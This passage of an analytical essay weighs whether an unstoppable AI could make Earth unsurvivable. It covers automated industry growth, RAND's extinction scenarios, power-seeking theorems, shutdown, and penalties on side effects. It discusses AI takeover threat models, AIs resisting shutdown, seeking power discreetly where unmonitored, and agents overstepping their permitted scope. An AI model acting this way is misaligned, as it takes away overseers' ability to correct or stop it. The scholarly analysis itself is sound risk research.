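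The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued that Drexler's assemblers were impossible. He wrote that a device would have to hold many atoms at once to control a reaction, and that its fingers would be too fat to fit in the space and too sticky to let go of the atoms. Drexler replied that his design had no such fingers and that ribosomes, the molecular machines in living cells, already build proteins one piece at a time. Smalley answered that ribosomes work in water, which limits what they can make, and asked what chemistry would work without it. Their exchange ended in 2003 without agreement. In 2006 the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably predict what such systems could eventually do.

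Some molecular machines can copy themselves quickly; a bacterium can divide in twenty minutes under ideal conditions. But this doesn't show that artificial ones could do so while making steel or computer chips. Davidson and Hadshar use living things as a guide to how fast small machines might replicate. One commenter on *The industrial explosion* asked why evolution should be expected to have found the best possible doubling time, since the cheetah doesn't set a limit on the speed of a vehicle. That is a fair point about what is physically possible, but it doesn't help predict how soon anyone could build such machines, or whether an AI could design them without a long series of failed experiments.

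The human fragility argument does not depend on molecular machines. Critch and Krueger's definition of prepotence sets no time limit, and an industry can keep growing even if each steelworks takes two years to build. But while molecular machines might act too fast for people to stop them even on the first day, people could stop large factories for years if they wanted to, because factories are easy to see and cannot move.

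### Experiments, spare parts and supply chains

Many engineers and economists find even an annual doubling hard to believe. Their basic objection is that intelligence is only one input to industry, and more of it does little to increase the others. An AI might design a new alloy in a second, but testing whether a part made from it will crack after ten million loading cycles means running ten million cycles. Engineers commonly test concrete 28 days after pouring it, and a new variety of wheat takes a growing season to test. Simulations can replace some experiments, but only where earlier experiments have shown that they are accurate.

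A formula that computer engineers call Amdahl's law gives the objection a mathematical form. If an AI makes a fraction p of the work k times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/k).

If 90% of the work goes a hundred times faster, the whole job goes only about nine times faster. Even if the AI did that 90% instantly, the whole job would go only ten times faster. The remaining 10% might be testing, transport or waiting for a permit.

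Supply chains make the problem worse. A machine that prints the most advanced computer chips has over 100,000 parts, and its Dutch manufacturer, ASML, buys from thousands of suppliers. A new chip plant takes several years to build. These machines wear out, and much of how to repair them is known only to the people who do it. An AI that ruined those people's living conditions before it could do their work would lose its own chips within a few years. Even if an automated industry could make 99% of its parts by weight, the missing 1% could still limit how fast it produced everything else.

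Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, add organisations to the list of bottlenecks. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed nearly everything, but over decades. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products and getting people to adopt them, each of which happens at its own pace. Factory owners could buy electric motors in the late nineteenth century, but most of the productivity gain came decades later, after they had redesigned their buildings and working methods around the motors. Where mistakes can kill people, Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to trail decades behind what the technology can do. In slides on the same subject, Narayanan stresses the big gap between models and products and notes that testing a model does not show whether a product built on it is useful. He and Kapoor also think that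 the danger comes from how much power an AI holds rather than how intelligent it is, and that people can decide how much power to give it.

The essay *AI is not normal technology* replies that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but that this does not mean they will stay gradual or that AI belongs with earlier technologies. People had to redesign factories around electric motors, whereas an AI that could do the work of managers and engineers could start new firms designed around it, instead of waiting for old firms to adapt. It could also run thousands of slow experiments at once, though this would save little time if each experiment depended on the result of the last.

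The bottleneck objection seems strong against weekly doublings and fairly strong against an annual doubling that begins soon. It is much weaker against premise 2 itself, because most of these delays last only years or decades. To defeat the premise, at least one bottleneck has to be permanent, or people have to use the delay to keep control. Human labour is the best candidate for a permanent bottleneck, since an AI that always needed human technicians could never become unstoppable. But the robotics industry explicitly aims to build robots that can do everything technicians do.

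### Robots and automated industry in late 2026

The robotics industry is growing from a small base. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* gives the following estimates for 2025.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | – |
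| Wheeled robots | 33 million | – |

If humanoid robot production kept doubling every six months, it would pass a billion a year in about eight years. Epoch AI warns against relying on that trend because it starts from a very small number, and considers the figures for quadrupeds and other established types more reliable. If humanoid production grew at the quadrupeds' pace, it would take about thirteen years to reach the same level.

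Epoch AI also looked at sudden jumps in demand. In the most comparable cases, such as mobilisation for the Second World War and drone production after the invasion of Ukraine, production growth sped up by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. On that basis, output of quadruped robots could double every 5 to 8 months and output of mature types every 10 to 16 months. Output of robotic arms currently takes eight years to double, so it is probably limited by weak demand rather than by how fast factories could make them.

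None of this is self-replication, since Epoch AI assumes throughout that ordinary human engineers, managers and factory workers run everything. The Japanese company Fanuc has used robots to assemble other robots for many years, at times for weeks with nobody on the factory floor, but people elsewhere make the steel, bearings and chips. No industry in 2026 makes all its own parts, materials and machines without human workers, and growth in the number of robots does not show how close anyone is to doing so.

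People may build most of the necessary industry themselves, however, because robots are useful and make money. In a paper on robotics and frontier AI, RAND, the American policy research institute, warns that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. It adds that the benefits of robots will probably outweigh the risks in most settings, and that existing security practices could reduce those risks if applied properly. If the warning is right, an AI could take over robots that people had already bought instead of building its first million in secret.

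### RAND's three scenarios

In May 2025 a team of three at RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the team, explained its method in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then tried to disprove it by examining three dangers often called existential: nuclear war, disease and a deliberately heated climate. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try, and did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

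They found no plausible way for nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Even if an AI fired all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, it could not hit everyone directly or irradiate all the farmland, and the fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. The team could not rule out extinction through disease, or determine whether it was likely. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The team thought that engineered pathogens might kill nearly everyone they reached, but communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find and kill those people some other way.

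The climate scenario came closest to disproving the hypothesis. According to Vermeer, speeding up ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, since people could move towards the poles. But far more powerful greenhouse gases exist, some of which last for centuries, and releasing a smaller mass of them than the plastic people make each year could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's conclusion that this is "a true extinction threat", although the team was unsure what AI would contribute.

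In all three scenarios, the AI would have to aim to cause human extinction, control the relevant physical systems, persuade or deceive people for long enough, and keep running without human maintainers. Vermeer wrote that causing extinction would be immensely challenging and that none of these scenarios could happen by accident. But he did not think it absurd that AI could do it, and he found it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four traits, perhaps even unintentionally.

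The study mostly concerns attempts to kill people, whereas the human fragility argument concerns unintended deaths, so some of the study's findings apply better than others. In both cases, an AI would need to control physical systems and keep running without human maintainers. Survivors would still spread out and adapt, which makes extinction less likely whatever the cause.

The claim that extinction requires intent does not carry over so easily to a world where humans have lost control. According to The Sociable's summary, the RAND team thought nobody could heat the planet that much unintentionally because doing it would mean hiding the work from human observers. This assumes that observers who saw the work would stop it. If nobody could stop the industry, there would be no need to hide anything, and harmful gases could build up as ordinary emissions. Some industries already release very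 powerful greenhouse gases as by-products, and regulation helps keep the amounts down. RAND's result is therefore good evidence that an AI cannot wipe out humanity by accident while people are still in control, but it provides little evidence about what could happen after they lose it.

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) makes a similar complaint. Conquerors seldom take over a country by killing everyone in it. The bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the country surrendered. By analogy, an AI would only need to break people's ability to resist, and could then take as long as it liked to do anything else. The order of events is plausible, but the example is selective. German bombing in 1940 and 1941 killed about seven times as large a share of Britain's population, and Britain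 fought on. The Dutch also surrendered to an army already occupying their country, and an AI without robots or human followers would have no such army.

### Whether people could switch it off

Nobody has tested whether humanity could stop an AI that had spread around the world. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, concludes that existing technical tools with global reach are unlikely to be reliable or effective, and that several would do enormous damage to people. This supports premise 2 less than it may appear to, because he considered only measures that the United States could take alone and at short notice, and left out more local ones such as cutting the power to data centres. If everyone agreed to stop the AI, as the definition of prepotence supposes, the owners of every power station and data centre could act together.

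Much therefore depends on how long people would have before an automated industry became stronger than they were. Output gives a rough measure of strength. In the table below, the automated industry starts with 1% of world output, and the rest of the economy grows by 3% a year (arithmetic).

| Doubling time of the automated industry | Growth during a two-month delay | Time until it outproduces the rest of the world |
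| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 week | About 400-fold | 7 weeks |
| 1 year | 12% | 7 years |
| 2.3 years | 5% | 17 years |
| 8 years, as for robotic arms now | 1% | 80 years |

An industry that doubled every week could become unstoppable before governments agreed on a response. If it doubled every year, people would have several years in which they could still shut it down, and speed alone could not explain why they failed to. They might fail because the industry made its owners rich, because each country feared falling behind the others, or because the AI hid what it was doing. An AI is not prepotent while a unanimous humanity could still stop it, but any of these could delay people until it had enough machines, energy and weapons to carry on against everyone's wishes.

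Present AI systems are a long way from being able to change the Earth beyond human control. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that today's AI is not capable of causing humanity to lose control. Although some agents acted outside their permitted scope in 2026, AI would first have to get much better at planning over long periods, evading oversight, gaining access to physical systems and resisting shutdown. These are mostly software abilities, which could improve faster than anyone can build factories.

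The hardest case to classify is one in which people can still switch the industry off but would die if they did. If AI-run machines grew most of the food and ran the water supply, stopping them all at once might kill billions. Under Critch and Krueger's definition, an AI that people can stop is not prepotent, however many would die as a result. In practice, a government would be very unlikely to switch the machines off, and the industry could meanwhile keep growing until nobody could switch it off.

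## Why a goal that leaves humans out could still destroy their surroundings

According to premise 3, pursuing most final goals hard enough would push the Earth out of the survivable range. An AI that nobody could stop would therefore have a reason to change the Earth, which it might otherwise leave much as it was. The case for this premise is that almost any ambitious goal requires energy and matter, and that an AI pursuing one may use up or ruin things the goal does not include.

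### Energy and matter for almost any goal

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis covers staying in operation as well as acquiring resources. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead" to illustrate the need to stay in operation.

An AI might ruin a planet by acquiring energy and matter, though not just by staying in operation. The danger comes mainly from open-ended goals, which an AI can always achieve to a greater degree. The pi calculator in Bostrom's example can always find another digit, and each digit takes some electricity and machinery. Even if it valued each extra digit less than the one before, it might still keep expanding. Suppose the value it places on having R units of energy is log R. Going from 1 unit to 2 adds log 2 to its score, and so does going from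 1,000 units to 2,000, so it gains as much from the twelfth doubling as from the first. In the waste-heat calculation, about twelve doublings of today's energy use were enough to make the Earth lose its water. An AI with this goal would stop short of that only if expansion began to reduce the number of digits it could calculate, for instance because its computers ran too hot.

Rob Bensinger's *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* includes this reasoning in a longer argument. The philosopher David Chalmers had asked for an explicit argument with premises and a conclusion, and Bensinger offered five premises about AI that can reason about the hard sciences at least as well as people. The first is that, by default, such an AI will want to kill all humans if it can, unless it values human survival as an end. The second is that it won't value human survival by default, and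 the third is that developers will soon make it capable enough to act. The fourth is that if these three premises hold, humans will go extinct unless a breakthrough in alignment or global coordination comes first. The fifth is that no such breakthrough is likely to come in time.

Bensinger points out that his argument needs a stronger, "catastrophic" form of instrumental convergence, in which a wide variety of goals favour strategies that kill everyone. He believes in it because humans are potential threats and use resources that could serve other ends, so most goals that place no value on human welfare would favour killing them if a method were reliable enough and used few enough resources. The human fragility argument needs only the point about resources, though it has to meet a similar standard. It is easy to show that most goals favour acquiring some resources, but premise 3 requires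 that they favour acquiring enough to make the Earth unsurvivable.

Bensinger counts a system as having a goal if it steers events towards some outcome, even if it has several goals at once, has no model of itself, or changes its goals over time. This broad definition makes his first premise apply to many kinds of system, but a system whose goals keep changing may not pursue any one of them for long enough to change a planet.

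### Variables that the goal leaves out

An AI can also wreck something it has no use for. In a 2014 comment for the website Edge, Russell observed that when an objective depends on only some of the variables in a problem, an optimiser will often set the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those, they may find the solution terrible.

A small example shows why. Suppose an AI divides 30 units of land among three uses, x, y and z, none of which can be negative. Its goal is to make log x + log y as large as possible, and z is the land on which people grow food. Whatever the size of z, the AI does best to split the rest evenly between x and y, which gives it a score of

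2 log((30 − z)/2).

This score rises as z falls, so the AI ends with x = y = 15 and z = 0. If it began with 10 units in each use, its score rises from 4.61 to 5.42 (using natural logarithms). The last unit of farmland adds less than 0.07, but the AI takes it because its goal includes no reason to leave any farmland. Even a slight weight on log z would keep some land for food.

The result depends on x, y and z drawing on the same units. Suppose instead that z has 10 units of its own, which the AI cannot use for anything else. The AI still raises x and y to 15 each, but it has no reason to reduce z or to protect it. It might damage z by accident, but nothing pushes z steadily towards zero. If x depended on z, as an orchard depends on bees, the AI would look after z for the sake of x.

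Premise 3 therefore needs at least one condition of human life to compete with what an AI is likely to pursue. Land and sunlight clearly do, since the same field can grow wheat or hold solar panels. A tolerable climate competes less directly. To keep the Earth cool, an industry that can release its heat for free would have to produce less or move elsewhere. Clean air competes in the same way whenever the cleaner process costs more, even if only 1% more, as in the metal refinery example. Other conditions, such as the strength of gravity, hardly compete at all because few goals would give an AI a reason to change them, but the argument needs only one condition to fail badly enough.

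### A theorem about incomplete goals

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general version of Russell's point in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a human wants to improve the world but can act only through a robot. The world has L attributes, and the human's utility U is a continuous function that increases with each of them. Physical limits allow only states for which C(s) ≤ 0, where s lists the values of the attributes and C also increases with each of them. Once the world reaches this limit, increasing one attribute requires decreasing another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

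The human cannot list everything she cares about, so she gives the robot a proxy, a substitute goal that depends on only J of the L attributes. The proxy is continuous and rises with each attribute it includes. The robot changes the world continuously, passes only through possible states, and eventually gets as close as it can to the highest score the proxy allows. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about how the robot works.

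If the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly, as in the land example, and use the resources this frees to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. That would increase its score, so the world would not yet be in its final state.

That need not be bad for the human, since the floor might be comfortable. The main theorem gives the conditions under which it is bad. If they hold, optimising any proxy that leaves something out will eventually bring the human's utility down to any given level or below, however low that level is. The first condition is that the floor of an unmentioned attribute is low enough. The second is that, for every level of utility, the set of possible states that give the human at least that much is compact. This means roughly that pushing the world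 far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level. If the robot's score never settles, the human's utility may recover between falls, but it keeps falling back. The compactness condition is also necessary. Without it, the robot could maximise some proxy while the human's utility kept returning above a fixed level.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the "sensitivity" of an attribute as the utility it adds per unit of the shared limit it uses up. Given some technical assumptions, the condition holds if the sensitivity of every attribute falls towards zero as the attribute grows. Most things people want have diminishing returns like this. For example, a second meal is worth less than the first.

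Their worked example is a company that recommends online content. It cares about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, but its algorithm maximises only revenue and engagement quality. The company's overall utility rises at first, then levels off and falls. A faulty goal can produce real improvements for a while, so a good early record does not show that it is safe to keep optimising.

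The theorem depends largely on the assumption that C rises with every attribute, which makes all the attributes compete with one another. This rules out cases like the separate store of farmland. The theorem also assumes that the robot optimises without end, which not every goal requires. The low floor is easier to accept, since nothing in physics keeps food or breathable air above the level people need. But utility could fall very low in the model without anyone dying, so a claim about extinction, such as the hypothesis known as Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, needs more than this theorem.

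### Two remedies and what they require

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that two changes to the model can prevent the loss. One is to limit the AI's impact. If the AI keeps every attribute the proxy omits at its starting value, and the proxy matches the human's utility for the remaining attributes, then any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in the human's utility. Suppose the land example starts with x = 5, y = 15 and z = 10, and the AI has to leave z alone. It does best by setting x = y = 10, which is also the best outcome for people who value all three uses equally. But the AI would have to hold constant many attributes that nobody has listed, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain hard to achieve reliably.

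The other remedy is to keep updating the goal, with the human looking at the world at regular intervals and either giving the robot a new proxy or switching it off. This guarantees nothing if the robot is wasteful, because between checks it might destroy a great deal of something valuable for a tiny gain in its score. The best guaranteed result with such a robot comes from switching it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it lowers attributes its goal omits only to raise those the goal includes.

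The human should then put the attributes with the highest sensitivity into the proxy. Near the current state, any gain in that proxy is a real gain for her, and she chooses a new proxy before the world has moved too far. With x = 5, y = 10 and z = 15, she would name x and y, let the AI take land from z, and step in before z became the scarcest of the three. If she keeps updating the goal and the AI leaves unmentioned attributes alone, she can reach the best possible state by naming the most and least sensitive attributes at each step.

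Updating a robot's goal works only if the robot changes the world slowly relative to how fast the human can react, and does not hinder her from changing the goal. A prepotent AI is by definition one that people cannot stop. It fails at least the second condition, because people who could change its goal could also stop it. They would have to finish correcting its goal before it became prepotent, whereas a limit on its impact would have to keep working afterwards without their help.

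### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Other researchers have tried to prove instrumental convergence itself. The best-known attempt is *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner, Critch and three colleagues. Thorstad (2026) restates their theorems in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* before criticising them. In their model, an agent moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward that depends on its current state, with later rewards counting for less. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well the agent could expect to do from there, averaged over the rewards it might have.

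One theorem shows that a state with more options gives at least as much power for "most" rewards. A state has more options than another if its possible futures include a copy of the other's, with the states relabelled. "Most" means that if you shuffle any assignment of rewards to states in every possible way, at least as many shuffles favour the state with more options as favour the other. A companion theorem shows that moving towards the larger set of options also tends to be optimal when the agent cannot reach either set by another route.

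For example, suppose an agent can either shut down for good or go through a door and settle in any of three states. Four different rewards can be assigned to these four final states in 24 ways. If the agent cares enough about the long run, it will go wherever the reward is highest. Only 6 of the assignments put the highest reward on shutdown, so the agent goes through the door in the other 18. With 99 states behind the door, it would do so in 99% of the assignments.

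The theorems are correct as mathematics, but they assume an agent that already behaves optimally, and the model does not represent how training gave it its rewards. Shutdown is usually modelled as a single state that the agent cannot leave. The model also does not include the Earth or any people the agent could harm. Turner and colleagues conjectured that agents that value the distant future almost as much as the present would tend to gather resources at the expense of others. As Thorstad notes, they gave little argument for this last step.

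### From useful to likely

Resources can be useful to an agent without being worth the trouble of getting them. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow argues that Bostrom's thesis doesn't account for this difference. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the money less than the time it would take. An AI whose only goal was to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would only delay the delivery by hoarding resources first.

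Gallow then asks what an ideally rational agent, whom he calls Sia, would do if nobody knew anything about her desires. He gives every possible world a random value for Sia. Every world has the same expected value, values above and below it are equally likely, and learning the value of one world reveals nothing about the value of another. He lets Sia care about both her actions and their results, so she might dislike interrupting her calculations to gather atoms. In any single decision, she is then just as likely to prefer A to B as the reverse, even if A is building a power station and B is doing nothing.

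He does find that Sia tends to favour options that leave less to chance, preserve her desires or give her more choices later. But he finds no general bias towards acquiring resources, improving her own abilities or staying alive. So he disputes the step from what would be useful to Sia to what she is likely to do. He concludes that instrumental convergence gives at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence would probably end in catastrophe.

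But comparing options two at a time can hide a pattern. Suppose Sia has ten plans, each equally likely to be her best, and nine of them begin with securing a power supply. Comparing any two plans shows no advantage for either, yet there is a 90% chance that her best plan begins with securing a power supply. The bias Gallow describes towards having more choices later accounts for some of this pattern, though he does not accept that having more choices is the same as having more power.

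More importantly, Sia's desires are random, so Sia is as likely to prefer a world with a thousand calculated digits of pi as one with a million. An AI built to calculate digits would want the million. In an online discussion of his draft, Gallow said that critics should object to how he spreads probability over desires, and asked what distribution they would use instead. His method suits a claim about AIs whose goals are completely unknown. If his result is right, ignorance of an AI's goals is not enough to support premise 3, which also requires that the goals AIs actually end up with will tend to reward producing more of something.

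Two other papers question parts of Bostrom's thesis. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that it needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. Such an account may be hard to give for goals in general, but it is fairly clear how more electricity would help the pi calculator produce more digits. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its own goals. If they are right, an AI might let its goal drift, but it would still need energy to pursue whatever goal it had at the time.

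### When power predicts behaviour

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to instrumental convergence. He represents an agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events that ends in a finite set of outcomes. The agent has more power at a given point in the tree if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over those outcomes. Like Gallow, he gives the agent random goals, but he assumes less about them. He mainly requires that no outcome is favored in advance, that no pattern of preferences is ruled out, and that the agent prefers some outcomes to others.

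If one option gives an agent everything that another does and more, the agent is more likely to choose it. If the larger range of possibilities extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and would even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to get it. Tarsney suggests that general-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing power may widen an agent's range in this way, though he admits that this is a considerable idealisation.

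But real options usually involve trade-offs, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will do. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. A second option lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25% and leaves each of the others at about 8%. An agent that dislikes only one outcome will choose the first option, because the second would leave about an 8% chance of that outcome. An agent that likes only one outcome will choose the second, which gives it a 25% chance of that outcome rather than 11%. So we can't tell which option gives more power without knowing something about the agent's goals.

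Tarsney accepts that power is useful for most goals but disputes how well this predicts what an agent will do. In a world with many powerful parties, like today's, he thinks it may predict fairly little. He makes an exception for an agent with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, which would let it bring about almost any outcome it wanted. Most agents would find that tempting, unless they already expected to do very well or would have to give up a great deal in the attempt. This exception fits the human fragility argument quite well, because the argument is about an AI that nobody can stop. However, an AI that humans can't stop could still face rival AIs that make expansion difficult or risky.

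Tarsney also points out that one agent's power does not always come at another's expense. If a group of friends would all accept any pizza topping that one of them suggested, each has complete power over the pizza. An AI might similarly become able to get what it wants without taking anything from people. But the human fragility argument depends on whether humans keep the land, light and cool planet they need, not on how power is shared. Covering a field in solar panels, for example, leaves little room to grow wheat, whoever controls the field.

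### How far an AI would go

Thorstad objects to a later step in the argument. He says that even if AIs would pursue power, the case for catastrophe also requires "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit", the claim that they would seek so much power that succeeding would permanently disempower humanity. As an example, he says money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people.

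This is a good reply to anyone who infers extreme behaviour from instrumental convergence alone. It is less effective against premise 3, because an indifferent AI has no concern for people that would hold it back. Premise 4 addresses whether real AIs will have such concern, and Thorstad thinks training is likely to provide it. Using an example of Russell's, he asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and to say whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. The model refused on moral grounds. That shows it understood what people would object to, but one answer in a conversation is weak evidence of how a system with real power would act.

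Thorstad also objects that Turner's theorems bear on the wrong claim. An AI that already wanted to disempower humanity would resist shutdown, but this does not show that it would want to disempower humanity in the first place. He also argues that the threat may be easy to fix by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can never leave, in which it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorems imply that most agents would choose to go there. The number of states was the reason for expecting an agent to avoid shutdown, so anyone who replies that a clever agent would see all of Dreamland's states as much the same has given up that reason.

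Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, regardless of what it would do if those values were shuffled. For example, Thorstad would help an old lady across the street. There are many ways to harm her, and most shuffles of his values would lead him to prefer one of those ways, but this does not mean that he is likely to harm her or that his kindness is a matter of luck.

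Together, these objections greatly weaken the case for predicting catastrophe by counting possible rewards. They weaken the argument from energy and matter less, because an AI that calculates pi can calculate more digits with more power stations, however anyone counts the states of the world. That argument still requires evidence about which goals AIs will have and whether those goals ever stop rewarding expansion.

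### Goals that can be finished

Some goals might avoid the pressure to expand without mentioning humans. Calculating a thousand digits of pi is much less dangerous than calculating as many as possible, because after a thousand digits there is nothing left to produce. But the AI may still act to make sure it has succeeded. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined an AI whose goal was to make exactly a million paperclips. It could never be certain that it had counted correctly, so it might keep building equipment to check.

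Suppose each unit of effort halves the chance of failure, so the chance of success after R units is 1 − 2^(−R). Ten units leave about a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure, and twenty leave about one in a million. An AI that cared only about the chance of success would always gain a little from one more unit. A goal that can be finished therefore greatly weakens the incentive to add more effort, but does not remove it.

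Telling the AI to stop trying once it is 99% sure removes the reason to do more, but it does not rule out doing more. A plan to cover the Earth with counting machines would also make it 99% sure. A better solution is to charge the AI for what it uses. If each unit costs c, it will maximise 1 − 2^(−R) − cR and stop at

R = log₂(ln 2 / c).

The AI stops expanding after about 9 units if c is one-thousandth, and after about 19 if c is a thousand times smaller. If the chance of failure fell more slowly, as 1/R, it would stop after about 32 and 1,000 units respectively. Either way, even a small penalty stops the expansion. But the penalty has to cover everything done on the AI's behalf, or the AI could reduce its own penalty by building another machine to do the work.

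Bensinger raises two problems with "mild optimisation", the idea of limiting how hard an AI tries. He warns that optimisers that seem mild often prefer to build, or become, ones that are not. He also thinks that mildness makes systems less effective, so developers who insist on it may end up with systems too slow to be useful.

### Deadlines

A deadline removes the reason to build anything that would be useful only after the deadline has passed. If an automated industry doubles once a year, it grows by only about 1% in a week, so an AI with a week to finish its work would gain almost nothing by building one. In ten years, the same industry could grow a thousandfold. If it doubled every week, it could grow that much in ten weeks. How much a deadline discourages expansion therefore depends on how long it is compared with the doubling time.

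A short deadline can nearly remove an AI's incentive to expand, but it gives the AI no reason to prevent damage that appears later. An AI that cares only about what happens before Friday might choose a process that releases a long-lasting greenhouse gas, because most of the warming would come too late to matter to it. It would also have no reason to switch off any machines it had left running.

### Penalties on side effects

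Under Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first remedy, the AI may not change anything its goal leaves out. A milder version only penalises such changes. One proposal they mention, by the researchers Armstrong and Levinstein, would penalise an AI for making the world differ from how it would probably have been if the AI had never existed.

In the land example, a modest change in the size of the penalty can decide whether the AI leaves the farmland alone or takes all of it. Each use starts with 10 units of land, and the AI's score falls by a penalty p for every unit by which z, the amount of farmland, changes. At the start, taking a little farmland gains the AI 0.1 per unit before the penalty. If p is at least 0.1, the AI takes none. If p is 0.08, it takes half. If p is below about 0.067, it takes all of it, as it would with no penalty.

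People would therefore need to know roughly how much the AI stood to gain before they set the penalty. They would also need a measure of change that included heat, poisons and farmland but not every harmless effect of doing the job. A very large penalty on any change would probably be safe, but the AI might then do nothing useful.

### Obedience

Developers could also give an AI no final goal except to follow instructions. An AI that always stopped when everyone wanted it to would not be prepotent, so reliable obedience would defeat premise 2 as well as easing the problem with premise 3. But until someone orders it to stop, an obedient AI has whatever incentives its instructions create. If its owner tells it to make as much aluminium as possible, it has the same reasons to expand as an AI whose final goal was to make aluminium. It may also have a reason to influence its owner to give it easy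 instructions, since it can be more certain of carrying those out.

Making an AI accept shutdown has proved difficult even in theory. Bensinger quotes Yudkowsky as saying that he and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tried and failed to find a coherent formula for it. They wanted an agent that would neither resist shutdown nor try to bring it about. An AI that scores more by continuing has a reason to resist, while one that scores more by shutting down has a reason to make people switch it off, perhaps by behaving badly.

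Training might make an AI obedient without a formula for obedience, by rewarding it when it follows orders and correcting it when it seeks power. But seeking power often leads to results that trainers reward, according to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. Correcting the attempts that trainers notice could therefore teach the AI to seek power discreetly, or in situations that nobody monitors closely.

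## What "most states" and "most goals" mean

An AI could pursue some goals hard without ruining the Earth. Premise 4 is that an AI's goals will not be among these exceptions unless someone makes sure that they are. People usually believe this because they think the exceptions are rare. But how rare they are depends on the measure, the rule that assigns weights to the possible goals, and people who disagree about premise 4 often have different measures in mind. Critch and Krueger's own version, which counts states of the Earth instead of goals, has the same difficulty.

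### A random planet and the real Earth

Critch and Krueger expect an "arbitrarily generated" prepotent AI to be deadly to humans, just as an arbitrarily generated planet would be. They are right about planets under almost any way of assigning the probabilities. If people need an average surface temperature between −20 and 40 °C, a planet whose temperature is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 1,000 kelvin has a 6% chance of falling in that range. The chance is 3% if the logarithm of the temperature is spread evenly instead. People also need other conditions, such as enough oxygen, which even the Earth's air lacked for roughly nine-tenths of its history.

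Unlike a planet drawn at random, the Earth starts inside the survivable range, and an AI would have to move it out. Critch and Krueger anticipate a version of this objection, that the conditions for survival may be easy to maintain because they have held for as long as people have existed. Elsewhere in the same report, they use a similar record to estimate the risk of natural extinction. Nature has not wiped out humanity in the past 100 centuries. Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of a first failure after n successes at 1/(n + 2), which makes the chance of a natural extinction in the next century about 1% at most. The record is good evidence about asteroids and volcanoes, which behave much as they always have, but not about a prepotent AI, which has never existed.

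A simple model covers the case in between, where the Earth starts out habitable and then changes. The model has eight conditions, each starting in the middle of its tolerable range. The AI shifts each condition by an independent, normally distributed random amount. The results depend on the size of a typical shift (one standard deviation).

| Typical shift, compared with the distance to the limit | Chance that one condition holds | Chance that all eight hold |
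| --- | --- | --- |
| One third | 99.7% | 98% |
| Half | 95% | 69% |
| Equal | 68% | 5% |
| Double | 38% | 0.05% |

The shift in the last row is only six times the shift in the first, but survival goes from nearly certain to nearly impossible. The objection fits the first row, and the planet comparison fits the last, where the change is so large that the starting point hardly matters. Prepotence alone does not determine which row applies, because people could survive some changes that meet the definition. An industry that kept growing would push the Earth towards the bottom of the table, but the reason to expect such an industry is premise 3, not the number of deadly states.

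### Many conditions at once

Critch and Krueger's other reason was that people depend on many conditions, so at least one is likely to fail even if each is unlikely to fail on its own. Suppose people need eight conditions to survive, and an AI's changes leave each one intact with probability 0.9. If the conditions are independent, all eight hold with probability 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43, so the risk to the species is 57%.

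This result relies on independence. Suppose that with probability c a single cause decides the fate of all eight conditions, so that they hold or fail together, and that otherwise they are independent. The chance that all eight hold is then

0.9c + 0.43(1 − c).

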